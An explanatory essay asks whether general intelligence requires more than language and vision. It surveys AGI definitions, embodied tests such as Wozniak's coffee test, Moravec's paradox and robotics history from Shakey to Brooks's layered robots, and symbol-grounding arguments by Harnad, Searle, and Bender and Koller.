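# Does general intelligence need more than language and vision? Acting, planning, controlling a body and self-maintenance

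## What is being claimed when people say language and vision are not enough?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks. Researchers disagree about how wide the range must be, and especially about whether it must include physical work such as cooking a meal or lifting a patient. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 grew out of programs that process text, and they now process images too. Many roboticists, psychologists and philosophers object that such systems lack something general intelligence needs. Some say it is a body, and others say it is experience of acting, persistence in a goal over weeks or months, or the ability to keep oneself running. People often conflate these objections and use evidence for one to support the others.

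### The systems and the vocabulary

A language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values) that engineers first train to predict text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then give the network a passage and adjust its values so that it assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. After training on enough text, the network can continue almost any passage, including following a question with an answer. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to earn a reward, such as one given for each program that passes its tests.

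The network takes in each token as a list of numbers. To handle images, a second network cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into the same kind of list, so words and patches can go in one sequence. Training on pictures paired with text links the patches to the words.

The system described so far produces an output only when someone gives it an input. An agent pursues a goal by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what it observes to what it does next. A language model becomes the core of an agent when a program runs the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it.

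Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and changes its surroundings. Bodies usually need closed-loop control, in which the system senses what its last action did and uses that to correct the next one. A person carrying a full cup of tea does this continually, but a dart thrower can't correct the throw after letting go. Engineers often use imitation learning, which means training a robot's policy to copy recorded demonstrations. Many demonstrations come from teleoperation, where a person drives the robot remotely. A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns from such robot data to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In direct control, a general model chooses the robot's movements itself, step by step, with no separate trained policy.

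### Four claims

"Language and vision are not enough" can be a claim about what "general intelligence" means. If the term includes physical skill, a system that can prove theorems but cannot fry an egg is not AGI. No experiment could refute this definition, so we can only ask whether it is consistent and useful. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) reports that people often picture AGI as inherently embodied, but defines embodied AGI as the overlap between AGI and embodied AI, which leaves room for AGI that is not embodied.

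The claim can also mean that nothing can think or understand without a body. Test scores are weak evidence here, because a system that passed every test on a screen might still be manipulating symbols without understanding them. The dispute is about grounding, the connection between a system's internal symbols and the things they refer to.

A more modest claim, about learning, is that a system could have general intelligence without the use of a body, as a paralysed physicist does, but could not have acquired it without acting. The usual reason given is that a system gets a good world model by acting. A world model is an internal model that predicts how the surroundings will change, including in response to the system's own actions. This is a causal claim about training, and a single system that became generally intelligent without acting would refute it.

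Another claim is that the capacities beyond language and vision are the hardest to build and will come last. Its supporters often cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy tends to be hard for machines. They are thinking of dexterity and of long-horizon tasks, which need many dependent steps before anyone can tell success from failure. Someone can accept this claim without having an opinion about how minds relate to bodies.

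It is consistent to accept some of these claims while rejecting others or leaving them open, as Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind do in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They compared nine definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. One principle is to judge what a system can do, not how it does it. This sets aside the claim about minds, since a system could then qualify as AGI whether or not it understands anything as people do. Another principle rejects the claim about the word by holding that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They leave the claim about learning open, since a body may turn out to be necessary for building the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. They also remark that physical capabilities seem to lag behind the others, which is a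 mild form of the claim about difficulty.

Other writers make several claims at once, and it can be hard to tell which one their argument supports. Spiegel, in *AGI is Not Multimodal*, argues that joining separate modalities into one large network will not, in the near term, produce a human-level AGI capable of sensorimotor reasoning and motion planning. Including those skills in the goal is a claim about what "AGI" means. Spiegel also recommends treating embodiment and interaction as primary, which is a claim about how to build AGI and could be wrong even if everyone accepted his definition.

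### What the definitions count

The most exact definition dates from well before language models. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and found a common core in them, an individual who interacts with its surroundings and succeeds or fails at something. They condensed this into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then into a formula:

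$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score and π is the agent. Legg and Hutter treat the agent as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, μ, is a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation and the next reward. The reward is a number for how good the agent's situation is, and it takes the place of an explicit goal. V is the total reward that π can expect in μ. The sum is over E, the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts about a thousandth as much as one with a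 10-bit description.

Some of the worked examples show what leads to a high score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low because it does well in one complex environment and badly in nearly all others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward scores higher. Planning also raises the score. In one toy environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a reward sixteen times as large as resting would have given in that turn. An agent that looks only one step ahead rests forever, except when it occasionally climbs by chance.

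The measure therefore includes acting and goals, but an action can be minimal. In another example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and the guess is the action, so answering an exam question would also count. The measure allows any sensors and actuators. Legg and Hutter even doubt that people would score especially high, because the human brain is so specialised for human senses. The formula therefore supports the claim that intelligence is a matter of acting, but not the claim that it requires a body. It also can't be used to rank real systems exactly, because K is not computable. *Universal Intelligence* offers a definition and leaves practical tests for later.

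OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Bricklaying and surgery are economically valuable, so this definition seems to require physical skill. But "most" could refer to hours, wages or occupations, and office work alone might be enough by some of these measures. Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021 and infer that the company did not mean to include robots.

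*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities worth ten per cent each, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The scale leaves out motor skills and touch because it is meant to grade the mind itself, not the quality of its sensors and actuators.

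The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out physical abilities that are part of the theory it is based on, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human ability, which psychologists built up from a century of test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen of the theory's broad abilities, which includes tactile, kinesthetic (sensing one's own movement) and psychomotor abilities alongside reasoning and memory. Leaving them out was a choice, perhaps a sensible one, that the research on human intelligence did not require. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of AGI definitions, points out a less visible omission that may matter more: this definition excludes autonomous agency and never states whether performance on request is sufficient. The scale covers planning only as devising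 a sequence of actions, without carrying it out, so a system could in principle score 100 per cent and never do anything unless someone asked.

Google DeepMind has since moved some way towards including the body. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a group that includes both Morris and Legg, list ten cognitive faculties and compare AI systems with a sample of adults on each. One faculty is generating outputs, which includes writing text, operating a computer, and controlling a body or robotic actuators. Touch and smell are only mentioned, because their importance for intelligent behaviour remains unclear. How much motor control counts depends on how scores within a faculty are combined, which Burnell and colleagues leave open. With a plain average, a high score for writing could make up for a very low score for motor control.

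Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AGI safety, includes physical skill in his definition of AGI. He means a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and possibly teleoperated robots that can autonomously do what ambitious human adults do, such as founding and running companies, carrying out research, learning new skills and operating arbitrary teleoperated robots after very little practice. The last item is based on the fact that people can do all sorts of jobs through a cheap, makeshift remote-controlled robot after a few hours with it. This partly answers the worry about actuators, because if a person and an AI drive the same robot and only the person gets the dishes washed, the robot's motors can't explain the AI's failure. The comparison is still not quite even, since the person has had decades of practice with their own body, but the definition doesn't limit what the AI may have learned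 beforehand either.

### Physical tests

Tests of AGI that involve a body are mostly informal. The best known comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) reports that he predicted in 2007 that robots would never make a cup of coffee, while Assembly Magazine reports that he challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his Silicon Valley house and brew a perfect cup. The task is difficult because the house is unfamiliar. In Wozniak's description, quoted on the blog Charcoal Design, the machine has to open the door, take a wrong turn, go back, find the kitchen and work out which object might be the coffee machine. Wozniak thought this drew on ten or twenty years of a person's learning. The blog's objection is that he confuses learning with problem-solving, since most three-year-olds could boil a kettle if they were tall enough. This is a fair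 criticism of the twenty-year figure, but the test is still valid because it requires the robot to solve problems in an unfamiliar kitchen.

It is less clear what a result would prove. A person who cannot use their arms would fail the coffee test without being any less intelligent, and a robot that passed might be bad at everything else. Morris and colleagues raise the second worry about a similar proposal by the psychologist Gary Marcus, whose five tasks for AGI include working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. They say it is unclear whether passing would be enough to count as AGI.

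Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, has a question on the date of the first general AI system. To qualify, one unified system must meet several conditions. One is a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. According to the copy of the criteria in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, participants may send text, images and audio. Another condition is physical: the system must be able to assemble a detailed scale model of a car, given suitable robot hardware and written instructions. A system that met every other condition would not qualify until it had built the model, so forecasts of the date depend partly on when robots will be able to do this kind of assembly.

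The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, prefers to judge AI by the jobs it can do rather than by tests. His *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* describes two such jobs. One is elder care, in which a robot lives with an ageing man for years. It picks up after him and handles a used tissue on the floor differently from a sock. Later it helps him out of bed and in the bathroom, supporting his frail body when he may no longer be able to explain himself well. If it notices that his pyjamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his children, it has to decide whether to keep the secret.

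The services logistics planner, which has no body, has to design a dialysis ward for a hospital. Brooks stipulates that nobody has designed one before, so there are no examples to copy. The planner decides how wide the corridors are, which way the doors swing and how the ward is staffed. It has to know enough about people to realize, without being told, that they get bored in waiting rooms and that bad weather will delay several patients at once. Brooks sets no passing score for either job. As with a PhD, which nobody earns through a multiple-choice test, it would take years of use and challenge to show whether the systems were any good.

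Brooks has argued for decades that AI should begin with bodies, yet one of his two model AGIs, a planner, has no body. He evidently does not think that AGI includes physical skill by definition. But his later essay, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, sets four research goals, including the manual dexterity of a six-year-old, and calls all four crucial for AGI. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to read dexterity as a step towards AGI rather than part of it, because researchers who work on dexterity will also learn what a planner needs. He also wants programs, "embodied or not", that can look after their own needs, which is a separate demand from dexterity.

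### "That is robotics, not AGI"

In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) make the fullest case that AGI needs a body while also answering an objection to that view. The objection is that AGI concerns high-level learning, planning and reasoning, and that navigation, obstacle avoidance and motor control belong to another field. Tan and Jaiswal answer that the same argument would also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract reasoning. Researchers in classical AI, which used hand-written symbols and rules, spent decades on such abstractions and found that they removed much of what made the problems hard.

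The point about consistency is a good one. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they do not want to grade sensors and actuators, yet they give a tenth of the marks to vision and another tenth to hearing, including credit for keeping a musical beat and for a natural-sounding synthetic voice. But one could restore consistency by removing the sensory tests instead of adding motor ones, since people who lose their sight or the use of their limbs remain generally intelligent. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) builds on this with its Helen-Hawking model, named after Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was paralysed for much of his life. An AGI of this kind has human-level cognition without human senses or dexterity, though it needs some means of dealing with the world, and a screen, keyboard and mouse might be enough. The comparison with vision and language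 thus shows that a general intelligence needs some channel to the world, but not that the channel must be a body. A defender of embodiment can reply that Keller had the use of her hands and that Hawking had walked for twenty years before he fell ill. That is true, but it bears on the separate claim about learning, which concerns how people acquire intelligence rather than what intelligence consists of.

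Tan and Jaiswal have another answer, which they consider more important. They argue that even abstract planning has to take account of the body that will carry out the plan and the place where it will act. No system can plan a feasible route without knowing the overhead clearance and how much weight the floor will bear, and a child-sized robot needs a different plan from a truck-sized one. They are right, and this counts against treating planning as pure logic. But it shows only that a general planner must know about bodies. Architects specify floors for machines they will never drive, and Brooks's planner sets corridor widths without ever walking the corridors. Whether a system can gain such knowledge without ever having moved anything is again a question about learning.

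Tan and Jaiswal's remaining argument is about proof. Since there is no agreed test for AGI, they expect its arrival to be a matter of judgement, and they think most discerning researchers will not be convinced until a system has run a robot successfully in live, uncontrolled conditions for an extended period. Superhuman chess and broad knowledge did not convince people, and good scores on written common-sense questions would not convince everyone either, which they think leaves embodied performance. They may well be right about what will convince experts, but this does not show that a body is necessary. The earlier successes could have lacked something else, such as the long-term memory for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT models zero, or reliability over months of ordinary work. Tan and Jaiswal describe the real world as stochastic, dynamic, uncontrollable and non-repeatable.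 A robot in a stranger's house faces all of those conditions, but so does a system that has to run a company for a year, which it could do without a robot body.

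## Why would picking up a cup be harder than proving a theorem?

Roboticists considered physical skill the hard part of AI long before language models existed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that engineers would struggle, and might fail, to make them see and move around as well as a one-year-old. This is the original statement of Moravec's paradox. Moravec also offered an explanation, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes at length and then attacks in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

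### The argument from evolution

Moravec's explanation starts from the age of human abilities. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Animals have been sensing and moving for about a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old.
2. The longer natural selection works on an ability, the more efficiently the brain carries it out.
3. People use the old, efficient abilities without conscious effort, so these seem easy, and the new, inefficient ones seem hard.
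4. A computer needs far more power to match what the brain does efficiently than to match what the brain does badly.

Seeing and moving should therefore be hard to build, even though they seem easy. Reasoning, which Moravec called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", seems hard but may be fairly easy to build.

Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*, had already tried to quantify this difference in efficiency. An average computer could add a million large numbers in a second, over a million times faster than a person. Yet a hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired as an adding circuit, could do a thousand sums a second, and a whole brain rewired this way would be 100,000 times faster than the computer. On this view, people are slow at sums because evolution never wired the brain for them, as it did for sight. Moravec estimated that the visual cortex does the work of 10,000 simple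 retinal operations every second, while a typical computer of the time took two minutes to do one. He concluded that computers were 100,000 times too slow to see as people do. (He miscalculated 10,000 operations a second as 3 million an hour instead of 36 million, so his own figures give a gap of over a million times.) He expected computers to become a thousand times faster each decade, so he forecast fair perception and movement within ten years and human equivalence within twenty, but neither arrived on time.

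Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, came to a similar view by trying to build a robot that could play with children's blocks. *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, describes how he, Seymour Papert and their students wrote hundreds of small programs for the robot in the late 1960s. Some found the edges of blocks, some used touch to check what the camera seemed to show, and some checked that each planned step had really happened. Even the rule that a builder shouldn't take a block out of a tower to make it taller turned out to be complicated. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". This doesn't depend on any view about evolution, and it had a practical consequence for the AI of his day, because programmers wrote their systems by hand and nobody can write down the steps of a skill without knowing what they are.

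### What makes the cup hard

In 1984 Moravec imagined asking one of his group's robots, Uranus, to go down a hall to the third door, go in, find a cup and bring it back. In his story the robot misses the second door because of garish posters and bad lighting, so it counts the fourth door as the third. It drives through that door towards a staircase, where a separate routine that constantly checks for drops takes over and backs it away. All of this happens before the robot gets near the cup, and picking up the cup is a single line in the program.

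A human arm has seven independent joint movements between shoulder and wrist, and the hand adds about twenty more. To bring the fingertips to the cup in a straight line, several joints have to turn at once at changing speeds, and each joint's motion puts a load on the others. Endless combinations of joint angles can put the hand in the same place, and some of them would drive the elbow into the table.

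The cup exerts no force on the fingers until they touch it, but a few thousandths of a second later it may exert a large one. If the fingers are stiff, a position error of a millimetre can be the difference between missing a paper cup and crushing it. A controller that works well in empty air can behave badly as soon as there is something to push against.

How hard to squeeze depends on things a camera may not show. If two fingers press on opposite sides of a cup, each with force *N*, friction can hold the cup up only if

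$$2\mu N \geq mg$$

where *m* is the cup's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ (mu) measures how well the fingers grip the surface. A half-kilogram mug weighs about 5 newtons. With a dry surface and a μ of 0.5, each finger has to press with 5 newtons. If the mug is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each has to press with 12.5. From the outside, an opaque mug looks the same full or empty. People feel the mug begin to slip and tighten their grip, but robots still have a poor sense of touch.

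Finally, a robot that drops the cup can't undo the mistake, and smaller errors add up. Moravec's earlier robot, the Stanford Cart, crossed a room in about twenty moves of a metre each, and the journey succeeded only if every move was accurate. If each move has a 95 per cent chance of success, all twenty will succeed only about 36 per cent of the time.

Chess has none of these problems. The arrangement of pieces on a board fits into 32 bytes, half a byte for each square, while Moravec estimated that a single good picture takes a million numbers. A chess program has an exact record of the position, can compute the result of every legal move, and can try millions of moves and take them back. A formal proof is similar. Each line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a simple program can check whether every line does. Proofs can still be hard to find, because the number of possible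 next lines is enormous and most don't lead to a proof. But a failed attempt uses only computing time, and a system can make a great many of them.

Robots are clumsy evidently in large part because of how their hands are controlled, not just how they are built. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks conceded in 2018 that practical robot hands had hardly changed in forty years. His company's 2017 gripper had the same basic design as one he had programmed in 1977, with two parallel fingers that slid together and apart. But he also pointed to the cheap plastic reach grabber that people use to pick things up off the floor. It has two fingers, one motion and no sense of touch at the tips, yet he thought anyone who had played with one had been more dexterous than any robot hand in history.

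### From Shakey to the robot vacuum cleaner

The first well-known attempt to control a robot by reasoning was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute, now SRI, worked on from 1966 to 1972. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* calls it the first mobile robot that could perceive and reason about its surroundings. A large remote computer ran it. According to the Computer History Museum's *Shakey*, its world was a series of rooms with blocks and ramps.

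Shakey was designed to plan and then act. Its vision program turned a camera picture into a symbolic description of the room. A planner called STRIPS then searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, using a list of what had to be true before each action and what the action would change. For example, to push a block off a platform, the robot had to be on the platform, and it needed a ramp to get there. So the plan was to find a wedge, push it against the platform, drive up and push the block off.

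Shakey planned well. Moravec still thought its planner, STRIPS, unmatched in 1984, and it could revise its plan when something unexpected happened. Shakey was much worse at seeing and moving. It needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene, and it carried out the block-pushing plan only in pieces. The room had clean walls and large, smooth objects, and Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, adds that SRI painted each side of the blocks a different matte colour and controlled the lighting. Moravec also recalls that the researchers, who were interested in reasoning, left the harder work of vision and control mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates.

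The Stanford Cart's builders concentrated on perception, and it could handle ordinary clutter. But it computed for about fifteen minutes before moving each metre and took five hours to cross a large room. At that speed, the scene can change before the robot has finished processing it. Brooks remembers that moving shadows confused it outdoors.

After a decade of this kind of work, Brooks was getting frustrated. MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019) dates his change of direction to December 1984, when he was hot and bored at his in-laws' home in Thailand. He says he thought about insects, which get around very well with few neurons. It seemed much more likely to him that evolution had started them with simple connections from sensing to action than with a three-dimensional model of the world.

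Brooks built his robots in layers, each a complete behaviour with its own path from sensors to motors. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes three layers in the first robot, Allen. The bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle and moved the robot according to the sum of the pushes. Allen would therefore sit in the middle of a room and move away quickly when someone came near. The next layer chose a random heading about every ten seconds, and the top layer steered towards distant places. Each new layer could override the one beneath it, but obstacle avoidance kept running.

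The robot Herbert wandered into people's offices and took empty soda cans from their desks. No part of its program sent another part a signal that it had found a can. A laser system lined the robot up with anything can-shaped. The arm began to move when it sensed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert took it and pulled back its arm just as if it had found the can itself. Another robot, Genghis, walked over rough ground on six legs without any central record of where its legs were. Brooks summed up the approach as "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses it often enough has little need for an internal copy.

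Brooks also argued from evolution. By his timeline, it took about three billion years to get from single cells to the first fish and insects, while agriculture, writing and expert knowledge all came in the last 19,000 years. He inferred that reasoning is rather simple once an animal can move about and stay alive. He also considered the opposite reading, that progress sped up because evolution had discovered symbols, in which case AI could start from symbols and skip the slow part. He answered that robots built on symbols performed worse than his. That was a fair answer in 1990, but it was about the symbolic programs of the day. Language models also start from symbols, in the form of human writing, and they can do much more than those programs could.

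The layered robots never got close to human-level tasks, and the cognitive scientist David Kirsh saw why early on, in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991). He read Brooks as claiming that about 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts, and agreed that a surprising amount of it can run on perception alone. Someone doing a jigsaw can look for the piece that fits, and a correct piece never spoils a later one. But someone making tea for guests has to know how many are coming, put out enough cups, and load the tray so that it survives the walk to the parlour. Reflexes like Herbert's can handle the pouring and stirring, but the number of guests isn't visible in the kitchen. Kirsh also thought such robots couldn't predict other people, take precautions or follow advice, because these tasks all depend on something the robot can't currently sense.

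Brooks rejected inner models less completely than critics supposed. In a reply reproduced in the historical review *Intelligence without Representation*, he said that he had rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit goals inside the machine, but allowed partial models of the world. One of his robots, Toto, built a map of landmarks and used it to find its way. But in 1990 he listed other unsolved problems, including how to get more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate and how to build new ones automatically. People were designing the behaviours and their priorities by hand, and the number of possible conflicts grows quickly, from 105 pairs with fifteen behaviours to 4,950 with a hundred. Brooks's group later built a humanoid robot, which Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998) presented as a way towards human-like intelligence, but the project had ended by 2003.

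The approach did succeed commercially. In *Peer Review*, Brooks traces the Roomba, which had sold over 30 million units by 2020, directly to his layered design. A descendant of that design controls characters in most video games. The design suits vacuuming because the task is more like the jigsaw than the tea. The robot can bump around a room, respond to whatever it meets and get most of the floor clean.

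### Is the paradox true?

Narayanan first objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one rating against the other. But the sample is hard to choose. Many tasks are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers solve them every day without remark. Many others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and researchers mostly leave them alone. AI researchers talk about the rest, such as football, which people can play and robots can't yet, or searching the web, which computers do far better than people. If you leave out the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the remaining ones will be easy for one and hard for the other. Narayanan concludes that the paradox is about which problems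 AI researchers find worth working on.

Before *Mind Children* came out, Allen Newell (1983), another founder of AI, had called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals were very difficult. Researchers had picked the tasks their own methods handled best. Those who worked with symbols took up puzzles, games and theorems, and those who worked with continuous quantities took up speech and image recognition.

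Narayanan also finds the evolutionary story highly dubious. When Moravec said that machines reason easily, he had in mind programs like STRIPS, which worked only in narrow, closed domains where someone had specified all the rules. Reasoning about open-ended matters takes common sense, which the paradox's supporters consider hard for machines. Reasoning may have evolved recently and still depend on everything animal brains learned to do before it, in which case there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to acquire easily. The story also doesn't help predict which task machines will master next. Narayanan thinks it has led people to expect superhuman reasoning too soon and worry too little about sudden progress in robotics.

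The best reply is to narrow the claim. Moravec was comparing things people can do, so undeciphered scripts are irrelevant, and nobody considers measuring brightness a human accomplishment. Within ordinary human abilities, the surprise was real. Shakey's builders expected the reasoning to be the interesting part, but finding the block held them up. I think the paradox therefore holds as a historical observation.

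 As a forecast it has to do more, because it has to get the order of events right.

### The record

Machines have managed some intellectual tasks before simple physical ones. Brooks recalls that a program by Jim Slagle outperformed MIT undergraduates on a freshman calculus exam in 1961, when no robot could reliably pick up a block. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no machine could have cleared cups from a table. In 2026 AI systems solved open problems in research mathematics, but still no robot could take over a home's general housework.

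Vision is an exception to the idea that the abilities that evolved earliest are the hardest for machines. Recognising faces is among people's oldest and most effortless abilities, and in 1984 Moravec called it a formidable problem to identify people, trees, doors, screwdrivers and teacups in a camera image. Yet Narayanan dates the breakthrough in object recognition to around 2012 or 2013, when deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) took over the field, and face recognition now unlocks phones. Vision systems still had limits, and in 2018 Brooks described how a few strips of tape made one of them classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Even so, machines could name teacups in photographs more than a decade before they could do research mathematics, which is the reverse of the order that evolutionary age would predict.

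Mathematics also took much longer than Moravec's view of reasoning would suggest. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he rated computers as roughly equal to people in very narrow areas of rational thought, such as playing chess or proving theorems. Reaching research mathematics took another 35 years, and the systems that managed it had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This supports Narayanan's suspicion that reasoning isn't an easy, separate skill. But he also described the problem of building AI that could reason well enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields like scientific research as still very much unsolved, which is out of date for mathematics.

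Moravec's premise about computing power is better supported than his premise about age. Narayanan notes that the main ideas of deep learning existed by the 1980s but couldn't be put to use until graphics chips were fast enough. This is roughly what Moravec would have predicted for sight, though he expected it much sooner. Deep learning also avoided Minsky's difficulty, because a network can learn to recognise a cup from examples without anyone knowing how people do it. But roboticists had the same fast chips, and robots still don't do the housework, so computing power can't be the whole explanation.

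How easily a system can practise and check its results may be a better guide to which tasks are hard for machines. Narayanan suggests something like this when he contrasts chess, where a program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, with law, where nobody can grade millions of arguments quickly and accurately. Mathematics has proof checkers, and object recognition had millions of labelled photographs. A robot learning to clear a table has few recorded examples to learn from, can practise only as fast as it can handle real dishes, and often needs a person to judge the result. This explanation also came after most of the events it explains, so it deserves some of the suspicion Narayanan has for the paradox. But it leads to a different forecast, because if the obstacle is a shortage of practice, a new source of practice could make physical skills improve quickly, however many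 million years evolution spent on them.

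## Can a system understand the world without a body?

Even if engineers found that source of practice and robots learned to clear tables, some philosophers would deny that the robots knew what a plate was. They would say the same of a language model that can describe every plate in a museum. They are asking how a symbol, or a state inside a machine, comes to be about anything, not how skilled the machine is.

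### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words, never to the things they refer to. A reader who already knows another language and something of the world might manage anyway, as the people who deciphered ancient scripts did. But someone learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone could never get started. He thought a program that manipulates symbols by rules is like this learner. Its symbols mean something to the people who read them, as the words in a book do, but nothing to the program.

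*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that a reader who knows enough of the words used in definitions can work out the rest. Not every word therefore needs its own connection to the world, but it remains to ask how many words must be learned by some means other than definitions.

Harnad proposed that those first words get their meaning from the senses. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the system keeps something like a copy of that shape, which is enough to judge how alike two horses look. To name a horse, the system must also learn which features separate horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" then attaches to whatever detects those features. Later words can build on earlier ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, can recognise the first zebra they see.

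This solution requires eyes or ears, but not obviously limbs or hunger. He also suggested neural networks as a natural way to learn the features. Networks trained on captioned pictures link the word "horse" to features of horse images, so by his 1990 standard they seem to have some grounding, while a network trained only on text has none. Harnad remains sceptical. His *Language writ large*, written as a dialogue with ChatGPT, holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding and suggests that their fluency comes from regularities in language itself. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree, arguing in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that even a text-only model can have internal states that refer to things outside language.

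### Searle moves into the robot

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, had already argued that no program could be enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and English rules for matching some characters with others by their shapes. People outside hand in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and hands back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

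Researchers at Yale replied with an early version of the argument for embodiment. They thought the computer would understand if it were inside a robot, with a camera to see and arms and legs to act. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out make the legs move, but he doesn't know this. Searle argued that he would still be matching shapes without understanding anything.

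Searle's argument doesn't support the view that AI needs a body, because if it works at all, it applies to robots as well as chatbots. He thought a machine would need the causal powers of a brain to understand anything, and he left open whether materials other than neurons could have them.

A common objection is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and then the system would contain nothing but him. But the man couldn't memorise a robot's camera and legs, so in the robot's case Searle could only insist that the whole system doesn't understand either. Harnad's theory gives a reason to doubt this, because it places grounding in the step from image to symbol, which is finished before a symbol reaches the man. Searle could answer that on a digital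 computer this step is just another program, whose arithmetic the man could also do by hand. The dispute is then about whether a person's failure to understand while doing the arithmetic is good evidence that a machine doing the same arithmetic doesn't understand either. No experiment can settle that, since Searle grants that the machine's behaviour could be perfect.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

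Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), made a related argument that does predict behaviour. They define meaning as a relation:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions in a language and the intents people can use them to convey, such as getting someone to open a window. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. A program trained only on text is given many expressions but never an intent, so they argue that it can't learn this relation, however much text it is trained on.

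In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting what one person will reply to the other, so it cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. Its small talk is convincing. But when the remaining islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send vague praise like the praise it has seen before. Later, the islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

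Language models in 2026 give sensible advice about bears. Whether this counts against Bender and Koller depends on how the models learned. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other evidence of what speakers intend, such as photographs or records of whether a conversation succeeded. They also accept that the tests programmers store alongside their code could give a learner partial access to what the code means. Developers now train leading models on captioned images, people's judgements of answers and programs that the computer actually runs, so an argument about systems trained only on text no longer applies to them.

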